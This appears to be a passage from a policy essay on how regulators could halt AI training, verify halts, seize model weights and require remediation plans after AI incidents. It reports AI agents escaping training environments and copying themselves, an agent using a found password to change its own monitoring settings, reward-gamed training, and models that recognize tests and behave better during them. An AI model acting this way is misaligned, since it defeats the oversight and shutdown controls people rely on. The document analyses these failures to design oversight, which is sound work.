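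The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic are much weaker evidence about a halt that a company opposes. Both companies chose the timing, scope and length, and judged for themselves when the work was good enough. Nobody has tried a six-month halt, during which researchers might leave for rivals. A company halted against its will would also have reason to look for loopholes in the order.

During the August pause, OpenAI needed weeks to decide which of its own workloads could safely resume, and a regulator would know far less about them. The regulator could therefore stop a whole category, such as tool-using training on the strongest models, rather than list individual runs, and release each workload once the company had shown that it was secure. The company, which knows its workloads best, would then have to do the sorting, and it would lose money while it delayed.

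### How an outsider could check

A **cloud provider** can count a customer's chips and cut off access to them, which makes it the only one of the four sources here that could enforce a halt. But it usually can't tell whether the chips are training a model or running one, and, as with compute caps, it is little help where developers own their data centers.

Power use is harder to fake. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips that each draw 1,000 watts when busy, including cooling, and 200 watts when idle. If they all stopped, consumption would fall from 100 megawatts to 20, which the electricity company could confirm. If the developer used the chips to serve customers instead, consumption would stay near 100 megawatts even though the training had stopped. An inspector would then have to judge from the pattern of power use. A large pretraining run keeps thousands of chips working in step, while customer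 demand rises and falls over the day. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognize because much of it consists of a model answering questions, as it does for customers.

**Logs** can show which job ran on which chips and which weights it loaded, but the company itself writes them. The flaw that METR and Redwood found shows that a company's records can miss what its own agents do, even if nobody means to deceive. Copying each entry immediately to a computer outside the company would protect it from later changes, but would not add entries that the system never made.

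People on site can ask why a cluster is busy and compare the answer with the logs. But a small team can't watch every data center, and laboratories limit what evaluators see, partly to protect their own intellectual property, as thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

When a run stops, an evaluator could compute a digital fingerprint of the checkpoint, a short code that would change if even one weight changed. If the company later resumes from a checkpoint with the same fingerprint, that checkpoint has not been secretly trained during the halt. The company could still have trained a copy under another name, so the evaluator would also need to trace the origin of each new model.

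These checks work best in combination and for the largest runs, since nobody could reliably detect a few chips fine-tuning a model for an afternoon. Outsiders also need to know what the company planned, or they can't tell a halted run from one that was never due to start. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment when a company begins training a new frontier model. If the company had to file it in advance, the regulator would have a start date to check against.

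### California's emergency shutdown order

The report California published on November 18 proposes capping recursive self-improvement and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Governor Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that included a "kill switch" requirement, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He changed his position amid public alarm over the break-ins.

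The most detailed account of the order is *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The developer would have the first duty to contain a failure. The state would step in only if there were a grave danger, such as a threat to lives or a major cyberattack, and the developer could not or would not act.

Officials would therefore need evidence of both danger and inaction. Inaction is fairly easy to prove if the state sets a deadline and the company misses it. Danger is harder to prove before any harm has happened. California law defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, one event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. Under that definition, the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have qualified, and the September incident certainly would not have. OpenAI acted on its own in both cases. The power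 to halt training is for a worse emergency than any in 2026, involving a company less willing to act.

The order would take effect at once and stay in force while a court heard the company's challenge, as directives to banks do during an appeal. A company therefore could not continue a dangerous run by suing. But if the order was mistaken, a company that won after two months would still have lost that time. Holding the hearing within days would shorten the delay while keeping the order's immediate effect.

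A complete shutdown would be the last resort. Companies would have to prepare protocols with their cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access, so that the state could choose the least restrictive measure that contained the danger. If an agent escaped during training, that might mean stopping the training run and the agent's copies while customers kept using released products.

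Independent technical bodies would also have to test the protocols regularly, to check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to demonstrate that they could shut down a model in an emergency. Testing may be the most useful part of the proposal, even if the state never issues an order, because a drill could reveal a failure before an emergency. In September, OpenAI's run did not stop automatically as it should have.

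The state would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and to 24 hours when a catastrophe is imminent. A model can do a lot of harm in a day, so the order is better suited to a continuing danger, such as agents still running on stolen hardware, than to a sudden one. The report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable. Legislators can turn the proposals into bills when they return on December 7, and Governor-elect Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority."

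### Lost ground and catching up

Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A report summarized by Fudan University in Shanghai similarly concludes that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer. It therefore proposes a joint, verified pause across several countries.

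The lead a developer loses by halting depends mainly on how long the halt lasts. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week halt could therefore use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. Competition with China is thus a weak argument against short halts but a serious one against a year-long halt. Thezvi, who thinks the lead over China is larger than Amodei does, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, since refusing would show that the race is not his real objection.

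The objection also applies less to an order responding to one developer's failure than to a pause for the whole industry. If a company can't keep its agents inside their training environment, nobody else benefits from it building a stronger model first. Rivals will gain while its training is halted, which is a reason to hold them to the same security requirements.

Another objection is that the company will quickly catch up. Suppose a run would take 90 days and a halt delays its start by 42. If the company's hardware grows fivefold a year and its methods improve threefold a year, its effective compute rises by about 37 percent during the halt. The same run then takes 66 days, and the model is finished only 18 days late. With frozen hardware and the same improvement in methods, it would be 31 days late.

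This catching up has a limit, because speeding up a run can't save more time than the run would have taken. A 180-day halt delays a 90-day run by more than 90 days, however much hardware the company adds. The larger worry is that the company will use its extra chips for a bigger run than planned, making the next model a larger jump and harder to test. A regulator could prevent that by letting the run resume only at its original size.

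Catching up after a halt also matters less if the company used the time to fix something. OpenAI's September pause delayed it by at most 11 days, and OpenAI says it fixed the weakness and found several others. If a halt ends with the same weaknesses in place, even a long delay achieves very little, so the terms for resuming work matter more than the number of days.

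## Government custody of model weights

A training halt leaves the weights with the developer. If a regulator cannot rely on the company not to use or alter them, the last measure on the top rung is government custody. The government could hold a locked copy in a federal vault or take over the whole company, and people often call both "nationalization."

### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | What the government holds | Nearest bank measure |
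|---|---|---|
| Sealed escrow | An encrypted copy that nobody may open unless a stated event occurs | Living will |
| Supervised storage | A veto over who may load the weights, which stay on the company's servers | Conservatorship |
| Compulsory transfer | The weights themselves, or the right to name the company that receives them | Receiver's sale to another bank |
| Government operation | A running model, and the power to decide what it does | Temporary bank run by the FDIC |
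| Ownership of the company | Shares, with or without votes | FDIC's 80 percent stake in Continental Illinois, a failed bank, from 1984 |

Software buyers already use escrow, in which an agent holds a program's source code and releases it to customers if the seller goes out of business. A sealed copy of a model's weights would similarly preserve the model if its developer failed, and investigators could use the copy as evidence. But escrow does nothing about a present danger, because the company can keep using its own copies. It therefore belongs low on the ladder, as a preparatory step.

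Supervised storage resembles a bank conservatorship, except that the supervisors would control only access to the weights, not the whole company. They could split the decryption key with the company so that neither the company nor the government could load the model alone. This works best for an idle model, because servers have to decrypt the weights to run it, and an engineer with enough access to those servers could copy the weights at that point.

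The comparison with receivership fails because weights are easy to copy. Once a receiver has sold a failed bank's loans, the old bank can't keep collecting the payments. A developer that hands over its weights still has them unless it deletes every copy, and its researchers still know how to train a replacement.

Running a seized model would also be much harder than running a seized bank. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the FDIC set up a temporary bank and sold most of it about two weeks later. Banks work in similar ways, and the FDIC has closed hundreds of them. No agency has run a frontier laboratory, and the only buyers with the necessary skills would be the developer's rivals.

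Owning a company's shares affects who directs it but does not by itself protect its model weights. A thief can steal weights from a government-owned company as easily as from a private one. Ownership can also last much longer than intended, and long after a frontier model would be obsolete. The FDIC sold its last Continental Illinois shares in 1991, and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which entered conservatorship in 2008, were still in it 17 years later.

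### Finding every copy

According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, a trained model's weights generally amount to a single computer file. A file of 2 trillion one-byte numbers would be 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could move it in about 27 minutes.

The company will have many copies of the weights. If 200,000 chips serve customers and each running copy needs 72 of them, about 2,800 copies are running at once. There are also backups, checkpoints from training, and versions that engineers have compressed or trained further for particular customers. Some copies are in data centers owned by cloud companies, sometimes in other countries, where American officials can't enter on their own authority. Outside testers or business partners may hold others.

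Digital fingerprints can identify exact copies of a model's weights, but compressing a model changes its fingerprint while leaving most of its abilities intact. Officials who search by fingerprint could therefore miss a compressed copy. Governments should require developers to keep a register of every copy, its location and the people who can load it, long before seizure is considered. An embedded evaluator could check the register by inspecting randomly chosen servers.

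Officials would also need somewhere safe to put the weights. *Certified Safe* cites research by RAND, a policy institute, which found laboratories' security inadequate and doubted that even large investments would keep out the most capable governments. American agencies have also failed to protect sensitive material. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency, and criminals used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Storing the weights offline would protect a model that nobody was using, but not one that an agency was running for thousands of officials.

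The government would have enough hardware to run the model for testing. The Energy Department's El Capitan supercomputer has about 44,000 chips, enough to hold hundreds of copies, though engineers would first have to adapt software written for the company's own machines. It would be far too small to replace a service with hundreds of millions of users.

Staff are a bigger obstacle, because the government can't order researchers to work for it. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard (2026) assumes that a determined government could change any law in its way and asks what would happen next. The author, who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, calls such labs "fickle and temperamental beasts." OpenAI's staff showed this when they threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft.

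Someone has to decide whether to keep the model, use it or delete it. Deleting it removes a target for thieves, but it destroys the evidence of what went wrong, and nobody can prove that the last copy is gone. If the government uses the model, it has a reason to seize the next one. A custody law should therefore keep the agency that holds the weights separate from the military and intelligence agencies that might want them, and require court approval before anyone runs the model for a purpose other than investigating it.

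### The Defense Production Act

When people discuss taking control of an AI company, they most often mention the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. But the act no longer contains the power they have in mind, which is the power to requisition property. Levin (2025), a Congressional Research Service analyst, explains in the testimony *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* that the original act gave the president this power. Congress let that part lapse on June 30, 1953.

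The surviving powers mainly concern supply. The president can put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, require companies to accept contracts, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. Other provisions authorize loans and purchases to expand production and let the government collect information from industry. The power over contracts expressly excludes employment contracts, so the government could not use it to make engineers stay.

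In February 2026 the Pentagon tried to use the act as leverage against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the military use its software for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to accept the military's terms. If it refused, the Pentagon might declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the act and use its software anyway. The Pentagon eventually used the supply-chain designation, which, as the law firm Jones Walker points out, Congress had designed to keep foreign adversaries out of military supply chains.

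Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, breaks the threat into separate demands. The government's power to move to the front of the queue for an existing product is well established. Whether it can get the same model without the company's usage rules is a close question, because the government would call that the same product on new terms and Anthropic would call it a product it doesn't sell. Forcing the company to retrain the model looks much more like demanding a new product. By default, a regulation lets companies reject orders for "an item not supplied," although the Commerce Department can override that default.

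Rozenshtein does not discuss an order to hand over the weights, but his test suggests how a court might see one. A company that sells only its model's answers could plausibly argue that it does not supply weights. The government would reply that it may allocate "materials" on whatever conditions it considers necessary. That wording is very broad, but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and courts are skeptical when officials claim vast authority from vague text. The power might work better on chips than on weights. The government rationed aluminum and copper during that war, and it could try to ration a cloud provider's computing power in the same way, leaving a dangerous developer with less.

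The act is also unreliable because most of it expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The latest stopgap spending law, which runs to December 11, 2026, extended the government's defense production powers again, as The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reports.

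### Seizure and emergency powers

Two other statutes do let a president take over a plant. Under title 10, section 4882 of the U.S. Code, the president can order products from industry in war or when war is imminent, and can seize the plant of a company that refuses. Under section 3816 of title 50, the government can take "immediate possession" of a company's plant, mine or other facility and operate it if the company fails to fill an order for goods that Congress has authorized for the armed forces or the nuclear program.

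Both statutes apply to companies that refuse to make something, so a developer would not violate either one by refusing to stop making a model. The government could place an order for the model and seize the developer's facilities if it refused to fill the order, but a judge might well see this as a pretext if the aim was to keep anyone from using the model.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and then freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. The president can take ownership of property only if the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and then only from foreigners who took part. The government could therefore use the act to block a sale of weights to a foreign buyer, much as it can with export controls, but not to take custody of an American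 company's weights. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a memorandum for the Institute for Law & AI, lists the act with the Defense Production Act and export rules among the most promising existing laws for overseeing AI, but adds that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation.

### The steel seizure case

The remaining question is whether a president could act without a statute. On April 8, 1952, hours before a strike was due to stop the country's steel mills, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of them and keep them running. American troops fighting in Korea needed steel. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

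Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of two laws that did allow seizures. One was the Defense Production Act's requisition power, which was still in force but, according to the government, too cumbersome for the crisis. The other was what is now section 3816.

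Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the 1952 steel seizure case became the standard test of presidential power. Under it, a president has the most power when acting with Congress's authorization and the least when acting against its will. Congress once granted a general power to requisition property for defense but let it expire, which weakens a president's case for seizing weights. Without a new law, a court would probably block a seizure within days. A court might hesitate if an AI agent were attacking the power grid at that moment, but Truman lost the steel case even though his lawyers argued that the country was in danger.

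The government could avoid the legal problem with seizing weights by getting the developer's consent. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts Truman's seizure of the steel mills with the government's recent stakes in companies such as Intel, which agreed to them. A developer could similarly agree to government custody of its weights in a consent order, but that consent might not be voluntary if officials had just threatened to cut off its customers.

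Congress could authorize custody directly and would face fewer obstacles than a president acting alone. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, find that the First Amendment may protect model algorithms or outputs to some degree without ruling out regulation. They study licensing and the classification of research, but a custody law would raise the same First Amendment question, especially if the government changed what a model would say.

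### What the weights are worth

*Youngstown* bears on whether officials may take the weights at all. Even if a valid law authorizes the seizure, the Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use without just compensation. The company usually can't use that requirement to stop such a seizure, but it can sue for compensation.

Model weights probably count as private property under the Takings Clause because they are trade secrets. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that copyright is unlikely to cover weights, because a mathematical process produces them without a human author, and that patents cover only some AI inventions. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the clause, in a case about data that pesticide makers had given to the government under a promise of secrecy.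 But there is little law on this question, and Feldman (2023) criticizes scholars for largely neglecting what "private property" means in the clause.

A trade secret loses its legal protection once the public knows it, so officials who published the weights, or let someone steal them, would destroy the secret they had taken. Sealed escrow leaves the secret intact and lets the company keep using it. The company would find it hard to show much loss, though it could argue that the extra copy increased the risk of theft.

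Compensation for a transfer is usually what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Developers don't normally sell the weights of their best models, so there is no market price. Suppose a developer trained a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days at $2 an hour per chip, which costs about $430 million, and expected $6 billion in profit before its next model replaced this one. Then the government banned the model's release and, two months later, seized it. The company would ask for $6 billion. The government might offer the training cost, or it might offer almost nothing because nobody would pay much for a model that is illegal to sell. The company would answer that courts ignore a fall in value caused by the government's own plan to take the property, and the two sides would dispute whether the ban was part of that plan.

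When the government takes property, courts base compensation on the owner's loss, not the government's gain. An agency that copied the weights and let the company go on selling the model might therefore owe little, even if the copy was worth billions to the military. If officials ran the whole company, the government could owe much more. In *Kimball Laundry* (1949), the Supreme Court made the government compensate a laundry for customers it lost while the Army ran it during the Second World War. Two years later, the Court made the government cover losses from a wage increase that officials had imposed at a coal mine seized during a strike.

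In some emergencies the government can destroy property without compensating the owner. In 1928 the Supreme Court ruled that Virginia did not have to pay for the value of cedar trees it destroyed because they carried a disease of apple trees, and in 1952 the Court denied compensation for oil depots that the Army had blown up in Manila as Japanese troops approached. A government that deletes a dangerous model therefore has a better case for paying nothing than one that keeps and uses it. This gives officials a modest financial reason not to seize models merely because they want them.

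Musser's advice for disclosure laws also applies to a custody law. A federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies reveal their formulas without giving them a way to claim compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a system that sent companies to arbitration first. A custody law with an arbitration panel would be less likely to be struck down entirely, and the panel could begin valuing the weights while the government already had custody of them.

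The government might avoid having to compensate the developer by forcing it to sell the weights to another company, because the buyer would pay. *TakeTok*, an article from the University of Chicago Legal Forum, describes TikTok's claim that the 2024 law requiring its Chinese owner to sell its American business or face a ban was an unconstitutional taking. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in December 2024, partly because the owner could still sell. But a forced sale of weights would give a model that one company failed to control to a competitor with its own incentive to use it.

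### Arguments for and against nationalization

The case for public ownership starts with the danger of leaving such systems in private hands. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he says he never meant for the government to rescue the owners. An American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which the government owned all the country's fissionable material until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

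The atomic comparison is weaker than it looks. Uranium is scarce and heavy, and a government that owns all of it can count it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that weights, unlike nuclear capability, can spread around the world within hours. It describes the government's aim as control over strategic uses, not ownership of the underlying science. Owning the American laboratories would also not give the government control over foreign models or published weights.

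*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) considers a narrower danger, in which a company's leaders use a very powerful model to seize power and the government is too weak to stop them. This is the most serious reason not to leave control entirely to a few executives. But the same model could also help a president, who already commands the army, seize power. Moving the weights from the company to the White House would remove one of the few institutions able to refuse a president. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance would have had little effect if the Pentagon had owned the company.

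Others argue for government control because of companies' incentives. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) observe that both companies' founders promised to put humanity's interest first, then came under the same market pressures as the giants they had distrusted. A public owner wouldn't need to please investors, although governments also race to build AI. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, even Altman said in early 2026 that building human-level AI might be better as a government project, though he thought this was unlikely to happen.

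The proposals closest to becoming law concern money more than safety. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. President Trump said in June that his team would look into giving the public a stake. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) reports talks about a 5 percent government share of OpenAI and argues that nationalization usually begins with stakes, subsidies and vetoes. Kalash favors small, nonvoting stakes whose returns could pay for public computing or retraining.

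The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that taking half of the companies' stock would violate the Fifth Amendment and give the government dangerous control over a vital industry. Courts rarely treat taxes as takings, but a tax on a handful of firms, paid in shares, looks much like a taking. Fortune objects that a stake in companies losing tens of billions of dollars a year amounts to a bailout. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports that Alex Karp, the head of the military software company Palantir, suspects that the companies want government involvement to escape copyright lawsuits.

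The main problem with using government stakes as a step on an intervention ladder is the conflict of interest. A government that owned half of a developer would lose money whenever its own regulator banned a release. A nonvoting 5 percent stake would reduce that conflict but give officials no power over the weights. Stakes may be a reasonable way to share profits, but they do not belong on a ladder of safety measures.

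Critics of nationalization also expect it to damage the industry. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* opposes both full and partial government ownership, citing the history of government control over communications technology. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, wrote that foreigners would distrust a developer partly owned by the U.S. government the way Americans distrust Huawei, Buntz reports. Putting several companies' models under one agency would also give thieves a single target. These objections are strong against permanent ownership of the industry but much weaker against holding one developer's weights for 60 days under a court order.

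The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* proposes talks between the United States and China on release thresholds and crisis communication, so that security officials in either country don't conclude that taking over their laboratories is the only safe choice. A seizure in one country could well prompt one in the other.

### A developer that refuses to stop

Suppose a regulator lawfully orders a developer to halt a training run because its AI agents have attacked other companies, and the chief executive announces that the run will continue. Government custody of the weights is a suitable response because the danger now comes partly from the people who control them. Fines would take months, and the company could finish the model by then.

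The main difficulty is advance notice. A bank usually gets 14 days, but the developer could copy the model to a foreign server in half an hour. The government would therefore have to act without warning and reach every site at the same time, with the cloud providers' help.

American law already has a similar procedure for private disputes. Since 2016, the owner of a stolen trade secret has been able, in extraordinary circumstances, to ask a federal judge to order its seizure without warning the other side. The court keeps the seized material and, if it is on a storage device, forbids connecting the device to a network without both sides' consent. A hearing must follow within seven days. Congress could adapt this procedure for model weights by letting the regulator apply and requiring proof of the refusal and of a serious danger.

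Supervised storage would probably be enough at first. Officials would take over the decryption keys and cut off the executives' access, while cooperating engineers kept the existing products running. If the company hid copies or kept trying to resume the run, the court could order the weights moved to a federal vault and all other copies deleted. Replacing whoever defied the order would matter at least as much, since the researchers could otherwise start again elsewhere. None of this would work if the company's model could defeat the officials sent to seize it, as in the coup scenario, so the split keys would have to be in place beforehand.

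### A developer that cannot contain its model

If a developer's executives obey every order but its agents keep escaping the training environment and nobody knows how, taking the weights would separate the model from the staff who understand it best. Moving the weights would create another chance to lose them, and the agency that received them would probably know less about containing the model.

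The company should shut the model down and store it offline under supervision, with a sealed copy for outside investigators. The government can help most outside the company. If the model has already copied itself onto other people's computers, securing the original does not affect those copies. The developer has no right to search for them, but officials can get warrants. In April 2021 a court let the FBI delete hackers' software from hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's email server software, without asking the owners first. Officials might be able to use a similar warrant to remove copies of a model in the United States, but removing copies abroad would depend on other governments.

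If months of work don't produce a safe way to run the model, the remaining options are to keep it sealed or delete it. Giving it to a rival with better security is a worse option because the rival would still have to show that it could contain this particular model, and it would gain a powerful system for less than the cost of developing one. A developer would also be less likely to admit that it had lost control if that meant giving its best model to a competitor.

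## Remediation plans and the conditions for lifting restrictions

A developer at any step of the ladder needs to know how to get its restrictions lifted. A bank does this through a capital restoration plan, which it must write once it becomes undercapitalized and carry out while the restrictions remain in force.

### The bank's plan

govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* lists what the plan must contain: the steps the bank will take to become adequately capitalized, the capital it will have in each year, how it will obey the restrictions in the meantime, and what kinds of business it will do and how much. The regulator may accept the plan only if its assumptions are realistic, it is likely to succeed and it would not appreciably increase the bank's risks. A bank therefore can't propose to earn back its capital by making riskier loans.

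Any company that controls the bank must guarantee that the bank will comply with the plan. The parent owes at most 5 percent of the assets the bank had when it became undercapitalized, or the amount the bank needs to meet its capital standards if that is less. If the bank had $100 million in assets at that point, its parent would owe $3 million for a $3 million shortfall and $5 million for a $7 million shortfall. The guarantee lasts until the bank has been adequately capitalized, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters.

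Under the FDIC's procedures manual, staff look for interim capital targets and a source for any new money in the bank's plan. They must check the bank's progress at least quarterly and consider whether another measure would work better. An undercapitalized bank that has no acceptable plan, or doesn't carry its plan out, faces the tougher measures of the next category down. Either failure is also a legal ground for seizing the bank, as Kaplan and Shafer point out.

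Banks with poor management or weak controls may have to write a different plan, which is closer to what an AI developer would need. Banks that the Federal Reserve supervises must submit the plan within 30 days of the request, according to eCFR's *Filing of safety and soundness compliance plan*. Regulators generally reply within another 30 days.

### Changes for an AI developer

An AI developer has to find out what went wrong before it can plan repairs, whereas a bank's plan can start from a known shortfall, such as $3 million. If the developer gets the cause wrong, it will repair the wrong thing. Its plan should therefore describe the failure and its cause, the repairs, the evidence that would show they worked, who will check that evidence, the deadlines, and what happens if the company misses them.

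A bank has 45 days to file a plan and its regulator has 60 days to review it, so the bank can go 105 days without an approved plan. The Federal Home Loan Banks, regional lenders that serve other banks, have shorter deadlines under eCFR's *Capital restoration plans*, which allows 15 business days for filing and 30 days for review. An AI regulator could allow ten days for each step, since the restriction would already be in force and the company would lose money by delaying. To move that fast, the regulator would have to accept a provisional diagnosis and let the company revise it.

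The rule against plans that add risk matters even more for AI. If a company punishes its model in training whenever the model's written reasoning mentions breaking a rule, the model may learn to keep breaking the rule without mentioning it. A regulator should reject any repair that makes a model harder to monitor in this way.

If a developer belongs to a larger group, money from its parent company would help less than it does at a bank. The parent should promise to supply the staff and hardware for the repairs and to keep the restricted model out of its other businesses.

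### A worked plan

One of the four hypothetical developers described earlier had a coding agent that used a password it came across to change its own monitoring settings. Suppose 400 researchers use this agent and nobody noticed the change for nine hours. The company has switched the agent off and stopped all training that gives models tools. Its investigators find four causes, and the regulator accepts this plan on day 0:

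| Cause | Repair | Condition for passing | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers kept passwords in files the agent could read | Remove them; give the agent temporary permission for one task at a time | No working password in 3,000 randomly chosen files | Day 20 |
| The agent could reach the system that monitored it | Move the settings out of reach; keep logs in storage that nobody can overwrite | Outside testers fail to change a setting or log entry in two weeks of trying | Day 35 |
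| Nobody on duty could stop the agent | Name duty officers with authority to stop any agent | In 30 surprise drills, staff stop every copy within 45 minutes of the forbidden act | Day 45 |
| Training rewarded finished tasks, however the agent finished them | Correct the scoring and retrain | No forbidden use of a password in 3,000 realistic tasks that leave one within reach | Day 75 |

The illustrative numbers follow a rule of thumb. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 3 in *n*. Thirty clean drills suggest that staff fail less than one time in ten, and 3,000 clean tasks suggest that the agent misuses fewer than one in 1,000 of the passwords it could take.

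The drills measure how long it takes to stop a run as well as how long it takes to raise an alert, because detecting a problem may be easier than stopping the run. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in OpenAI's September incident, the monitoring system flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Staff then took about two and a half hours to stop the run.

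The dates also have to follow the order of the work. The company needs tool-using training to retrain the agent but has stopped it, so this training restarts in a sealed environment once the first three repairs pass. If the retrained agent passes on day 75, then 40 researchers may use it for 30 days, with a person approving every change to the company's code. All 400 may then use it for 60 days while the checker reads a sample of its logs. If nothing goes wrong, the restrictions end on day 165.

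By then the company may want to replace the agent. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but hoped to build later models from the same base model. The plan must therefore cover any successor, which would have to pass the 3,000 tasks and the 30-day trial before wider use. Otherwise the company could escape the plan by giving the next agent a new name.

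The regulator assigns an embedded evaluator to do the checking and pays them from a common fee. The company never sees the test tasks in advance, and it must tell the evaluator within a day about any further case of an agent exceeding its authority. Under OpenAI's disclosure framework, any employee can flag misbehavior, but technical staff decide what to publish, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. In this plan, employees' reports also go to the evaluator.

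If the company misses a date, the agent stays off. After two weeks the halt extends to the company's other internal agents, and after four weeks the regulator can require a new executive to take charge of the repairs. The company may request an extension before a deadline, and the evaluator advises on the request. Falsifying logs warrants a sanction, however well the repairs are going. Banking law similarly makes hiding records from an examiner a ground in itself for seizing a bank.

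### Repeated tests and quiet periods

A single round of tests can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose each of the 400 researchers gives the agent 25 tasks a day, and the agent oversteps its authority in one task in 10,000. The company would have about one violation a day, but a test of 1,000 tasks would find no violations about 90 percent of the time. Ruling out that failure rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 tasks without a violation.

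Repeated tests help only if the company reports all of them. If a faulty model has a 20 percent chance of passing each round, it has a 67 percent chance of passing at least once in five rounds. The checker should therefore see every attempt and change the tasks each time.

A period without incidents may mean that the repairs worked, that the restricted agent had no chance to misbehave, or that nobody looked. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misbehavior, the earliest from October 2025, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. It had acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that the company had known. An outsider counting months without incidents that summer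 would therefore have overestimated the total.

If every incident restarts the quiet period, a company also has a reason to hide incidents. A better rule would restart the period for serious incidents and for any the company concealed, but not for minor ones it reported promptly. The period should count only time when the agent is doing real work, as in the last two stages of the worked plan.

### Models that recognize tests

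Unlike a drug, an AI model can sometimes distinguish a test from real work, and it may behave better during the test. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not quite as well as people did.

This weakens the calculation behind the plan's last condition. Suppose the agent recognizes 80 percent of the 3,000 tasks as tests and behaves well on those regardless of how it would behave otherwise. Only the other 600 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test, and 600 tasks without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below one in 200. The 80 percent figure would itself be an estimate, so this limit would be uncertain too.

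OpenAI has proposed that developers track how often models recognize tests and set levels at which further work is blocked, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Such a level is useful only if the measurement is accurate. A model may recognize a test without saying so, and a company that trains the model to stop remarking on tests will lower the measured rate without changing the model's ability to recognize them. The checker can make recognition harder by building tasks from real work logs and mixing them into the agent's ordinary workload.

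For this reason, the first three conditions in the worked plan deserve more weight than the fourth. An agent can't use a password that isn't there, whether or not it suspects a test. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company's strongest models attacked its training systems and found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. These discoveries are strong evidence because each one is a real weakness. If the same models found nothing in a later round, that would be weaker evidence, since they might have missed a gap or held back. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, which makes it more important that human testers, or another developer's model, also test the systems.

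### Safety cases as exit evidence

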